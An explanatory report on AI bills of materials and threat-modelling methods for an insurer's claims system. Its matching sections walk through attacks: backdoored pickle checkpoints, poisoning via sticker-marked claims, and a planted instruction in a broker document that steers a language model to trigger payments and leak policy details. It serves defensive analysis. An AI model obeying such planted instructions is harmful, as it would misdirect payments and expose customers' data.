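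The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX first appeared in 2011 as a way to describe software packages and their licences, and OWASP released CycloneDX in 2018 to help find vulnerable dependencies, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026). CycloneDX added fields for models and data in version 1.5, in June 2023.

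SPDX followed with version 3.0 on 16 April 2024. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describe its two new profiles, which are sets of fields for a particular purpose:

- **The AI profile** covers a model's origin, architecture, training, limitations and safety.
- **The Dataset profile** covers where the data came from, how someone collected and processed it, its intended use, and any biases or sensitive content.

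The working group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. It made only five mandatory for models and six for datasets, because it wanted a short list that people would fill in rather than a comprehensive one. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that organisations often choose SPDX for licence compliance and CycloneDX for vulnerability management. CycloneDX is therefore the more natural choice for a threat register, though both formats can describe the insurer's model and training set.

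### An entry for the checkpoint

The entry below describes the checkpoint that the insurer downloaded. It largely follows the examples in OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*. The publisher, model and hashes are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "bom-ref": "pkg:huggingface/example-vision/damage-base@7c1e04b",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-vision/damage-base@7c1e04b...",
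  "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Vision" },
  "supplier": { "name": "Hugging Face" },
  "name": "example-vision/damage-base",
  "version": "7c1e04b...",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a94f20d6..." } ],
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ]
}
```

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models, each in its own repository (a folder of files with a recorded history). Models often lack version numbers like those of software packages, so the guide uses the commit hash, a code that identifies one revision of the repository. The guide enters the host in CycloneDX's "supplier" field. For example, it lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer of a Qwen language model and Hugging Face as the supplier.

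The SHA-256 value in the entry is the hash of the weights file. If the insurer later computes a different value from the file on its server, someone has changed or replaced the file. A matching value does not mean the file is safe, because the file may already have contained a backdoor when it was downloaded.

The entry also omits the file format, and an analyst needs to know whether the weights are in a pickle file. Repositories often contain several files. OWASP CycloneDX allows a separate component for each, and the file name would usually show the format. The insurer's fine-tuned classifier needs an entry too, with this checkpoint listed in its pedigree, the part of CycloneDX that records what a component derives from.

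### How teams generate inventories

Software can produce part of the inventory. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of SBOM tool: those that read package and build files, those that analyse compiled programs, and those that search source code. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which different tools produced different lists from the same software.

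For models, OWASP's AIBOM Generator takes the name of a Hugging Face repository and converts its public information to CycloneDX. Someone has to write down the rest by hand. Each source would miss something in the claims system:

| Source | What it finds | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Package files | PyTorch and its dependencies | A checkpoint that an engineer downloaded separately; the hosted language model |
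| Model repository | The checkpoint's publisher, revision, licence and declared datasets | Undeclared training data; the insurer's own fine-tuning |
| Monitoring of a running program | Libraries and models that the program loads | Anything that this particular run did not use |
| Contracts and interviews | The language model's provider, the payment tool, the source of the training set | Whatever the provider keeps private; changes since the last interview |

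The hosted language model is the hardest component to describe. The insurer knows the provider, the model's name and the address of the API. It cannot compute a hash of weights it does not have, so under CISA's rules it should enter the hash as unknown. It knows only what the provider discloses about the training data.

The provider may also change the model without changing its name. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the operator. An insurer that records the model's name once a year therefore knows only roughly which model it is using.

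An inventory can list the payment tool and the language model's permission to use it, which is enough to identify the threat from a planted instruction. It cannot show which calls the model will make, because the model decides during a claim whether to call a tool. If the insurer later let the model find and connect to new tools by itself, an inventory made before deployment would not include them, so the team would also need logs of the tools the model used.

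### How complete are AIBOMs for public models?

The largest measurement so far is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026). Starting from a snapshot of 2.9 million model records, they kept the models with more than 100 downloads and ran OWASP's AIBOM Generator on them. They analysed 97,940 AIBOMs, a figure the abstract gives as about 97,500.

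The generator also scores each AIBOM out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories, works out the share of fields present in each, and multiplies that share by the category's points.

| Category | Points | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as the model's purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic component information, such as name and licence | 20 | 82% |
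| Model card (a publisher's description of a model), including datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% |
| External references, such as links to code and papers | 10 | 68% |

The generator then reduces an AIBOM's score by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and by 20% if four or more are. It takes off another 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing.

The average score was 54.3, and scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7. The category averages in the table add up to about 57 points, so the penalties took off nearly 3 points on average.

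Even a score of 54 is rather generous. An AIBOM earns 20 points without any information about the model, because the four required fields are the name and version of the format, a serial number and the version of the AIBOM itself. The generator also awards points for fields with no useful content. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

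Other results probably understate what publishers document. No AIBOM included intended use, ethical considerations or evaluation metrics. Some of the publishers of nearly 98,000 models must have described what their models are for, so the generator probably failed to extract this information. Erfan and colleagues warn that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear.

Individual types of model can also differ from the average. About 84% of the sample were text-generation models. Only 39% of all the AIBOMs named a training dataset, compared with 84% (914 of 1,082) of those for image classifiers, the insurer's type of model.

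### Which missing fields matter for finding threats?

Many of the missing fields would not help an analyst find an attack. For each field, the table gives the share of AIBOMs in the study that included it and how the insurer could use it.

| Field | Present in | Use in finding threats |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% | Looking up reports about this model |
| Download location | 99.99% | Checking whether the file came from an approved source |
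| Licence | 73% | None; it matters for legal compliance |
| Training datasets | 39% | Finding poisoned data, or personal data that the model might reveal |
| Technical limitations | 17% | Sometimes finding inputs that the model misreads |
| Research paper | 14% | Little directly, though it may describe the training data |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% | Finding problems that the publisher already knows about |
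| Intended use | 0% | Noticing that the insurer uses the model for something it was not built for |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% | None |

The datasets are probably the most serious gap in this list. Suppose researchers discover that someone planted doctored photographs in a public image collection. If the checkpoint's entry names its datasets, the insurer can check within minutes whether the publisher used that collection. Without that field, the insurer would have to ask the publisher and might never get an answer.

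The base model matters for the same reason. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular model, a team can trace the models fine-tuned from it only if the inventory records each model's base model. File hashes also matter because they reveal whether a file has been replaced. Erfan and colleagues don't report how often analysts would have either piece of information. If a file hash is missing, an insurer can partly make up for it by comparing its own copy with the revision identified by the commit hash.

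The completeness score is therefore a poor guide to how useful an AIBOM is for security. A publisher can raise the score by adding an ethics statement, but the analyst learns of no new threat from it. The 269 models with the top score of 68.7 were mostly well-known language models, and some were copies that others had compressed and republished. Each such copy adds another party who could have tampered with the weights, but the score does not reflect this risk.

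Some documentation fields are indirectly useful. The documentation named a dataset for 65% of models with a linked research paper, compared with 35% of those without one. An analyst choosing between two similar checkpoints could reasonably prefer the one with a paper, because its history is more likely to be traceable.

### Signed and verifiable inventories

Everything in a model card is the publisher's own account. A publisher could name a clean dataset and train on a different one, and the AIBOM generated from that card would contain the same false statement.

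Safronov and colleagues designed TAIBOM, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, to make more of this checkable. It uses digital signatures, which let anyone confirm who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the insurer used TAIBOM to fine-tune its classifier, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The insurer computes a hash of the training set and signs it.
2. It does the same for the training code and the list of libraries that the code uses.
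3. After training, it signs a hash of the new weights, together with a record of the data and code that produced them.
4. It links the weights to the software that runs the classifier, and signs that as well.

Anyone can later recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed ones. If an intruder edits the stored weights or relabels old photographs, the hashes will no longer match. If the insurer learns that a library was vulnerable, it can follow the links to every model trained with that library.

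Safronov and colleagues also list data poisoning among TAIBOM's uses, but its hashes only reveal changes made after the data is signed. The fraud ring's photographs are already in the training set when the insurer signs it, so the hashes match and the poisoned data looks intact. TAIBOM would help afterwards by showing the insurer which versions of the classifier were trained on those claims.

The paper argues that SPDX and CycloneDX lack cryptographic links between training data, weights and the information about them. The criticism is fair, but both formats can store hashes, and the CISA guide now calls for SBOM authors to sign their inventories.

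Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on honest data providers and signers, so "trusted" does not mean "secure". They have not yet worked out how to withdraw a signature when a component is later found to be compromised. They suggest signing only samples of very large datasets because signing all the data is impractical, but this would miss changes outside the samples.

Radanliev and colleagues focus on what happens when a program runs. Their system extends CycloneDX for trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. It lists the installed software before a job starts, records which libraries and models the job loads, and hashes the results at the end. A signature then ties the results to the inventory. The system would catch an undeclared checkpoint that an engineer downloaded by hand, provided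 the monitored job loaded it.

The paper reports reproducing the recorded software with 98.7% fidelity across four isolated environments. The differences came from operating system libraries that the original inventory had missed, so even monitoring during the run left gaps. An analyst's time per check fell from 110 to 41 minutes. These results are self-reported and come from controlled and replayed tests, and a company whose systems change every week might save less time.

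Their sample inventory also shows how easily formats diverge. It gives the model the type "ai-model", whereas the CycloneDX guide uses "machine-learning-model", so a program that searched for the CycloneDX term would not find the model.

Neither system lets the insurer check what the checkpoint's publisher did before uploading the file. The insurer could check this only if the publisher signed its own training records, and the same is true of the language model's provider.

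### Who asks for inventories?

The G7's cybersecurity agencies have published the most detailed official list for AI. It appeared on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. It followed the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The list calls its fields "minimum elements", but the working group states that they are not mandatory.

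Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 fields in the G7 list and argue that such a voluntary list cannot serve as a baseline. They consider some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They also object that the G7 list was not developed through broad consultation, whereas software companies, open-source developers and security researchers helped define the original SBOM minimum. They propose a smaller set of fields that organisations could supply today. Their point about consistency is persuasive, since a program cannot compare two inventories if each author understood a field differently.

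In the United States, CISA said in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their dependencies, including data. Friedman and Leiserson report that a working group in CISA's SBOM community has since described the main uses of an SBOM for AI. The agency's July 2026 guide also applies to AI software, but it omits any extra fields that AI may need and creates no new requirements.

In the European Union, as CISA notes, the Cyber Resilience Act makes an SBOM part of the technical documentation that a manufacturer must prepare for any product with digital elements. The EU's AI Act does not require an AIBOM, according to Friedman and Leiserson, but it requires technical documentation that covers software components, training datasets and the origin of the data.

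The insurer built its claims system for its own use, so the Cyber Resilience Act's duty probably falls on the companies that sell it software. The insurer's best chance of getting an inventory for the language model is to ask for one when negotiating the contract with the provider.

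## How is a component matched to threats?

The insurer's inventory lists a classifier, a training set and a payment tool, but not what could go wrong with them. A team can find candidate threats in three ways. It can look up each component's type in a list of threats, check whether a known attack would work on the system, or work out what an attacker could do to each component and compare this with what known attacks require.

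### Looking up threats by component type

In the simplest lookup, the team applies STRIDE to each element of the data flow diagram and crosses out the threats that don't apply. A data flow, for example, has no identity for an attacker to assume, so the team records spoofing under the process at either end. People with little knowledge of attacks can do this, but the results are vague. "Tampering with the training set" could mean an intruder changing labels or a fraud ring submitting staged photographs, which need different controls.

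Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, adapted the checklist to machine learning. Their method, STRIDE-AI, borrows a procedure from engineering called failure mode and effects analysis:

1. The people responsible for an asset list its functions.
2. The team notes which of these functions depend on other assets.
3. It lists the ways in which the asset could fail to perform each function, with causes and effects.
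4. A security analyst works out which security property each failure violates, and therefore which STRIDE category applies.

The function of the insurer's training set is to provide the classifier with correctly labelled examples of damage, and those labels depend on the handlers' decisions. The training set fails if enough labels are wrong. If an intruder changed them, the failure violates integrity, so the threat is classed as tampering.

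Mauri and Damiani also redefine the six properties, because the usual definitions fit machine learning models badly. Availability normally means that a service responds, but in STRIDE-AI a model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. If someone fills a classifier's training set with junk data and the classifier then responds promptly but with guesses, that counts as denial of service.

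Their definition of confidentiality for a training set is more formal and compares two models. Let *f* be the training set, *e* any entry in it and *r* a random entry. One model is trained on *f* and the other on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with *e* replaced by *r*. The training set is confidential if an observer can infer the same information about *e* from either model. In the claims system, someone who queries the classifier should learn no more about a neighbour's claim than if the neighbour had never filed it. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test because it labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar stored example, so anyone who receives the model also receives its training data.

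After this analysis, Mauri and Damiani provide tables that list the threats for each type of asset. The claims system fits them as follows.

| Component | Closest asset in STRIDE-AI | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Deployed model | All six |
| PyTorch | Training library | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service |
| Training set | Labelled data | Spoofing, tampering |
| Language model | Deployed model | All six |
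| Policy documents | Raw data (a loose fit) | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Payment tool | None | – |

For the first four components, this gives 17 candidate threats instead of the 24 from plain STRIDE, but some of the missing pairs matter. The labelled data entry leaves out information disclosure, although the insurer's training set contains customers' photographs that an intruder could steal. The raw data entry leaves out tampering, even though Mauri and Damiani mention in the same row attackers who secretly modify raw data. An analyst who followed the table strictly would miss the planted instruction in a policy document.

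A fixed list also doesn't reflect the controls a system already has. Mauri and Damiani address this with a threat tree, which breaks a threat down into the conditions that make it possible. Their example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. An attacker could tamper with its training data by adding false readings or changing the labels on genuine ones. The analyst crosses out the false readings, because a device at the power station signs each reading. The label changes remain a threat, because the company adds the labels after the device has signed the data. The insurer has a similar problem, because signing photographs on arrival would not protect the handlers' decisions, which later become the labels.

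### The Berryville list

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a security research group, published a more detailed lookup in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020). It divides a generic machine learning system into nine parts and lists risks for each. An analyst maps a real system onto these parts and then works through the lists. The insurer's classifier could be mapped like this.

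| Part | Risks | In the claims system | A risk from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | 13 | Claimants' photographs | The model's own output returns as training data |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | Resizing photographs and attaching labels | An attacker who knows the filtering rules designs a photograph to pass them |
| Datasets | 7 | Training, validation and test sets | Someone poisons the examples |
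| Learning algorithm | 11 | Fine-tuning | Someone changes the training settings |
| Evaluation | 7 | Tests before release | The test photographs are too similar to the training photographs |
| Inputs | 5 | Photographs in new claims | A claimant alters a photograph to mislead the model |
| Model | 5 | The fine-tuned weights | The downloaded checkpoint contains a backdoor |
| Inference algorithm | 6 | The program that runs the classifier | Confidence scores help an attacker improve an altered photograph |
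| Outputs | 7 | The result that handlers see | Someone changes the result on its way to the handler |

These add up to 69 risks, and ten more concern the system as a whole. McGraw and colleagues give the total as 78 rather than 79, probably because two of the inference risks share a number.

The list includes risks that need no attacker. If the handlers see the classifier's result before they decide a claim and tend to agree with it, its mistakes become labels in the next training set, and the next version learns them. McGraw and colleagues call this looping, and STRIDE has no obvious category for it.

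The drawback is a long list in which many entries, such as training that fails to settle on a solution, are mainly engineering problems. McGraw and colleagues themselves call it "dauntingly large". They also mostly set aside attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, so the PyTorch flaw has no clear place in the list. For the language model, the insurer could use BIML's 2024 analysis, which adapts the list to large language models.

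### Automating the lookup: ThreatFinderAI

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built an early tool for this kind of lookup, called ThreatFinderAI. Its procedure has seven steps:

1. The user names the most important asset and the security property to protect, such as customer data and confidentiality.
2. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols, each of which represents a type of asset.
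3. The tool reads the assets from the diagram.
4. It looks up threats to them in a graph built from three sources: a report by ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS.
5. The user decides which suggestions are relevant.
6. The tool suggests controls.
7. The user estimates possible losses, and the tool simulates the remaining risk.

To test the tool, von der Assen and colleagues first asked four experts to model a healthcare data platform without it. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They found 44 threats, all of which were among the 96 in the tool's graph.

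Seven other people then modelled the same platform with the tool. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, and only two had practical experience with AI. According to the experts, four of the seven found all the relevant threats. These four included data scientists and, more surprisingly, a pharmacist with little knowledge of AI. The participants rated the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of about 62, which the paper calls acceptable.

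The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the graph already contained every threat on the experts' list. A user who identified the assets correctly and accepted all 96 suggestions would have missed nothing. Only 46% of those suggestions match the experts' list, although some of the rest might be finer variants of the same threats. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users had to discard less relevant threats but do not report how many users kept by mistake. The study also had no comparison group that worked without the tool, so it cannot show how much the tool helped. The experts who wrote the list also judged the participants' models, and von der Assen and colleagues concede that the list may be incomplete.

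A second test shows how filters shorten the list. It involved a law firm that wanted to use a language model to draft objection letters. The tool found ten assets in the diagram and displayed the four that mattered for confidentiality. For customer information, it suggested six threats. The team excluded those that arise during model development, which left three: data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database.

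The team did not examine the case files further because the files came from an outside service and were not critical to the firm. This was risky because the model reads the files, and an instruction planted in one could make it put confidential details into a letter, although an adviser would check the letter before it went out.

### Starting from an attack

A lookup treats each threat separately, but an attacker usually needs several steps. McGraw and colleagues make this distinction, describing an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks. A team can therefore start with a sequence of ATLAS techniques and ask whether each step would be possible on its system. For the malicious checkpoint from the earlier sections, the team would ask these questions.

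| ATLAS technique | Question | Answer at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Can the attacker get a suitable model? | Yes, the original is public |
| Manipulate AI Model | Can the attacker hide commands in the file? | Yes, if it is a pickle file |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Could an engineer download the attacker's copy? | Yes, unless the insurer enforces a list of approved publishers |
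| User Execution | Would the commands run? | Yes with an unrestricted loader; possibly with the restricted one before PyTorch 2.10.0 |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Could the server send claim records out? | No, if it has no outside connection |

Under this approach, an attack is in scope only if every step is possible (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025, *Threat Modeling for AI*). An isolated server would therefore rule out this sequence. The checkpoint would still be unsafe, because the hidden commands could delete the claim records or edit the classifier's weights. The team would have to check those outcomes as separate sequences.

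A team can also start from a broader category of attack. Pankajakshan and colleagues take each entry in OWASP's list for language models and identify the components it depends on. In their invented example of a university's virtual assistant, prompt injection depends on an input filter that role-playing prompts can evade, a weak password policy, the model's tendency to be helpful, and logs that nobody reviews. At the insurer, the same exercise would connect the document store, the language model and the payment tool, which a lookup would treat separately.

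### Starting from what an attacker could do

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel propose a third method. The team using it records what an attacker could do to each asset, then checks which known attacks this would allow. The researchers define eight types of asset.

| Asset type | Example in the claims system |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A claimant's photograph; the text sent to the language model |
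| Outputs | The classifier's result; the language model's request for a payment |
| Output details or explanations | The classifier's confidence score |
| Dataset | The training set; the store of policy documents |
| Model parameters | The classifier's weights |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The accuracy that a new classifier must reach before release |
| Validation or monitoring results | A report that the classifier misjudges hail damage |
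| Hyperparameters | The settings for fine-tuning |

PyTorch is not on this list because the method treats a library as a place where a flaw may give an attacker power over an asset. For instance, an attacker who used the PyTorch flaw to run code might be able to change the classifier's weights.

Security analysts usually describe harm to an asset as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide the first two into four capabilities each, which makes nine with availability.

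| Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| **Reading** | |
| Inspect | Read the whole asset |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from its effects |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it |
| **Changing** | |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part without restriction |
| Make limited changes | Change only some of it, or only in certain ways |
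| Influence | Affect it by changing something else |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read the rest |
| **Availability** | |
| Withhold | Prevent others from using it |

A strong capability usually includes weaker ones. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a dataset can also read it, add to it and delete it. The paper's rules about which capabilities include others are deliberately cautious. For example, the paper assumes that someone who can make limited changes to an asset can also read part of it, and leaves the team to rule this out where it isn't true.

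Capabilities usually weaken as they spread, in two ways.

- **From a part to the whole.** Suppose an attacker fully controls one source of training data but cannot see the others. Over the combined dataset, the attacker can only contribute.
- **From one asset to another that depends on it.** Someone who can make arbitrary changes to a training set can only influence the model, because the training process decides what the model learns from the changes. In the same way, control over an input gives influence over the output.

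The threats to a component also depend on the stage of the system's life. Training software needs to read the dataset but not write to it. If the insurer gives it read-only access, an attacker who takes over the software cannot alter the stored photographs, but could still alter copies as the software uses them.

### Comparing capabilities with attacks

The method has two lists. One describes attacks in general and gives the minimum capabilities that each requires. The other, which the paper calls the adversary footprint, describes a particular system. The procedure is as follows:

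1. For each known attack, record the weakest capabilities with which it would still work.
2. For each stage of the system's life, identify the assets present and the capabilities that known flaws would give an attacker.
3. For assets from outside, such as a downloaded checkpoint, record what an attacker may already have done to them and justify that assumption.
4. Compare the lists. An attack is in scope if, for every capability it requires, the footprint contains one at least as strong over the same asset.
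5. Choose controls for the attacks in scope.

Step 3 lets a team include systems it cannot inspect. The insurer, for instance, can record how much it trusts the language model's provider and why. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept the producer's reputation, records of an asset's origin, or wide use and outside research as reasons for trust. None of these proves that a model is sound, so the register should mark the entry as an assumption.

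The paper illustrates step 1 with backdoor attacks on an image classifier. An attacker could put a trigger pattern into a public dataset, alter stored training data, compromise the software that prepares images during training, or submit innocent-looking images to a company that collects them. Submitting images requires the least of the attacker, who only has to contribute to the training set. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker must also be able to make limited changes to a later input by adding the trigger.

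An ordinary customer of the insurer meets both requirements. The customer could file several genuine claims with the same sticker visible in every photograph. The handlers would have no reason to reject them, and the classifier might learn to associate the sticker with damage. The customer could then submit a photograph of an undamaged car with the sticker on it. The comparison shows that this customer has the necessary access, but not how many claims the attack would take or whether it would succeed.

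### An outsider who can add text to the document store

Suppose brokers send policy documents to the insurer, and a program adds them to the searchable store without checking them. An outsider who poses as a broker can submit a document. The footprint develops in four steps:

1. The outsider can make arbitrary changes to their own document but cannot read any other.
2. Over the store as a whole, this weakens to contribute.
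3. When a customer's question matches the document, the program adds a passage from it to the language model's input. The outsider can therefore contribute to that input, without seeing the question.
4. The model's output depends on its input, so the outsider can influence the output. A request to the payment tool is part of that output.

The team then compares this footprint with what attacks require. The backdoor requirements below come from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, and the other rows apply the same reasoning to the claims system.

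| Attack | Minimum capabilities | In scope for this outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction triggers a payment | Contribute to the language model's input | Yes, because the model may call the payment tool |
| A backdoor in the image classifier | Contribute to its training set; make limited changes to its input | No, because the store is not part of the training set |
| Copying the language model's behaviour through queries | Control its input; inspect its output | No, because the outsider cannot see the answers |
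| Stealing details of another customer's policy | Contribute to the input; partially inspect the output | Apparently not, for the same reason |

The last answer depends on whether the payment tool lets the model write a free-text reference. If it does, the planted instruction could tell the model to pay the outsider and put policy details in the reference. The outsider could then read part of the output, which would bring the theft into scope. The team would find this only by asking where each output goes.

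A "yes" in the table means only a candidate threat. The insurer's search program might never select the passage, the model might not follow the instruction, or a handler might have to approve every payment. The table helps the team decide where to check for such conditions first.

This result is much more specific than the lookup results. STRIDE-AI's closest entry for the document store does not include tampering, and plain STRIDE would only give "tampering with the document store". The footprint shows how an outsider can get from a document to a payment and why they cannot reach the classifier.

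### How well has Intel's method worked?

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to Enterprise RAG, an open-source system that answers questions from a company's documents. They list seven assets, including the source documents, the database of searchable text, the language model, users' queries and the model's responses. They identify three weak points: requests that bypass authentication at the gateway, prompts that get past the LLM Guard filter, and access to the database.

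One analysis lists three capabilities an attacker needs for a jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its restrictions: writing specially designed queries, getting past the filter and receiving the unfiltered answer. It concludes that the documents and the database have strong protection but that the filter might fail, so the company should concentrate on the filter.

The conclusion is plausible, but the example is a weak test of the method. It mostly uses broad terms such as "read" and "write" instead of the nine capabilities. It also lists "execute (jailbreaking)" as a capability, which assumes the attack that the analysis is supposed to discover. An experienced analyst could probably have picked out the filter without the method. The paper does not report how many threats the method found or missed, or how long the work took. Intel has built software that automates the comparison,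 but the paper gives no measurements for that either.

A second example in the paper is a coding agent that could install a malicious package by mistake. The text lists four requirements for the attack, including influence over the model that writes the code, but the summary table omits that one. The difference could change the result of the comparison, because an unnecessary requirement could rule out an attack that would work.

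The comparison can also produce false candidates by combining the powers of different attackers. Suppose the outsider can only add text to the language model's input and an employee can only read its output. Neither could carry out a threat that requires both, but the procedure as printed would still list it, because it only checks whether each capability appears somewhere in the footprint. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise teams to record what different attackers could do. To avoid these false candidates, the insurer should keep a separate footprint for each type of attacker and combine them only where people might work together.

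### The case for and against starting from attacks

The three methods differ mainly in what a team has to know and how much of its work it can use again.

| Method | Knowledge needed | Usual source of false candidates | Work when a new attack appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by type | The type of each component | The list ignores the system's design and existing controls | Someone updates the shared list, and each team checks the new entry |
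| Starting from an attack | The attack's steps and the whole system | Few, because the team checks every step | The team examines the system again for the new attack |
| Starting from capabilities | What flaws allow; separately, what attacks require | Cautious assumptions and combined attackers | Someone breaks the attack down once, and teams compare it with their footprints |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that starting from attacks becomes impractical as AI systems and the number of attacks grow. A team would have to re-examine its system for each new attack, and it often can't see the outside systems where some of the attack's steps take place. Their method also makes the work easier to divide, because a hardware specialist who knows that a fault can briefly alter a model's weights can record this without knowing which attacks on AI could use it.

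These advantages are real but smaller than claimed. ATLAS techniques recur in many attacks, so a team using ATLAS could also reuse its answers. Once the insurer has established whether an engineer can load an unapproved file, it can use that answer for every sequence that includes User Execution, as long as nothing relevant has changed. It could also record an assumption for a step at its provider, as Intel's method does for outside assets. Intel's method also requires someone to study each attack before listing that attack's minimum requirements.

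Starting from an attack also has advantages that the paper barely discusses. A sequence preserves the order of events, so the team can see several points where it could detect or stop the attack, while the footprint mainly shows whether the attacker has the necessary access. A sequence from a real incident also shows that the attack worked somewhere, whereas a combination of capabilities may be possible only in theory. If a manager asks whether an attack on another insurer could happen here, checking that attack step by step is the quickest way to answer.

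The main danger of starting from attacks is that a team will examine only those it has heard of. Capabilities only partly address this, because the comparison finds only attacks already on the list. But a footprint can still warn a team when no known attack matches. For example, the insurer can see that a stranger's document should not be able to influence a payment, even without a published incident.

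Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining their method with an attack-based one. The insurer could sensibly start by using a lookup to draft the register, since a lookup takes little work and covers the ordinary components. It could then draw up footprints for the places where outsiders supply photographs or text, and check a full attack sequence whenever ATLAS adds an incident at a similar company.

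## How are matched threats scored and ranked?

Matching can leave a team with dozens of candidate threats, too many to deal with at once. To decide where to start, most teams give each threat a score that combines how likely it is with how much harm it would do.

### Multiplying likelihood by impact

A team that knows an event's probability and cost can multiply them to get the expected loss. For example, a 10% chance per year of losing $5 million gives an expected loss of $500,000 a year.

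Teams often lack such figures, so they rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings instead. These ratings are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. An impact of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The product can therefore rank threats wrongly. In this invented example, the last three columns show the real figures, which the team does not know.

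| Threat | Likelihood rating | Impact rating | Product | Probability per year | Cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10% | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 12 | 40% | $100,000 | $40,000 |

Threat B has the higher product, but threat A's expected loss is more than 12 times as large. A would cost 50 times as much as B, but its impact rating of 5 is less than twice B's rating of 3.

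The ranking can also depend on how the team numbers its levels. For example, it may change if the team keeps the same five impact levels but numbers them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

| Threat | Likelihood rating | Impact level | Product with levels numbered 1 to 5 | Product with the new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | Fourth | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| D | 3 | Third | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

D ranks first with the old numbers and C with the new ones. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either set.

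Ordinal ratings are still enough to rank one threat above another if it is rated higher for both likelihood and impact, however the team numbers its levels. When one threat is likelier and the other more harmful, even rough estimates of probability and cost are usually a better guide than the product of the ratings.

### OWASP's ratings

OWASP's machine learning list gives each entry three ratings:

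- **Exploitability** is how easily an attacker can carry out the attack.
- **Detectability** is how easily someone can notice it.
- **Technical impact** is how much damage it does to the system.

OWASP presents these as samples for the scenario under each entry and leaves the actual assessment to each system's owner.

Each component needs its own rating, separate from the threat category's, because the same kind of attack may be easy against one component and nearly impossible against another. For example, outsiders have a regular opportunity for data poisoning (ML02) if a classifier retrains every week on photographs from the public, but almost none if a company trained it once on photographs its own staff took. The impact also depends on how the output is used. A mislabelled picture is a nuisance in a photo album, but the same mistake could be expensive if it leads to a payment.

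In OWASP's 2017 list for web applications, detectability meant how easily an attacker could find a weakness, so a high rating increased the risk score. In the machine learning list, it mostly concerns whether the victim would notice the attack, so a high rating should reduce the score. A team that reused the 2017 formula for machine learning threats would therefore wrongly raise the scores of attacks that are easy to notice.

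### What CVSS measures

A team can often look up a published score for a flaw in a software library. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer has a numerical value. Under version 3.1, an analyst might rate the PyTorch flaw CVE-2026-24747 as follows.

| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
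| Where can the attack come from? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Does someone else have to do something? | Yes, load the file | 0.62 |
| How badly does it affect confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High for all three | 0.56 each |

CVSS combines these values in two parts:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84
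- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

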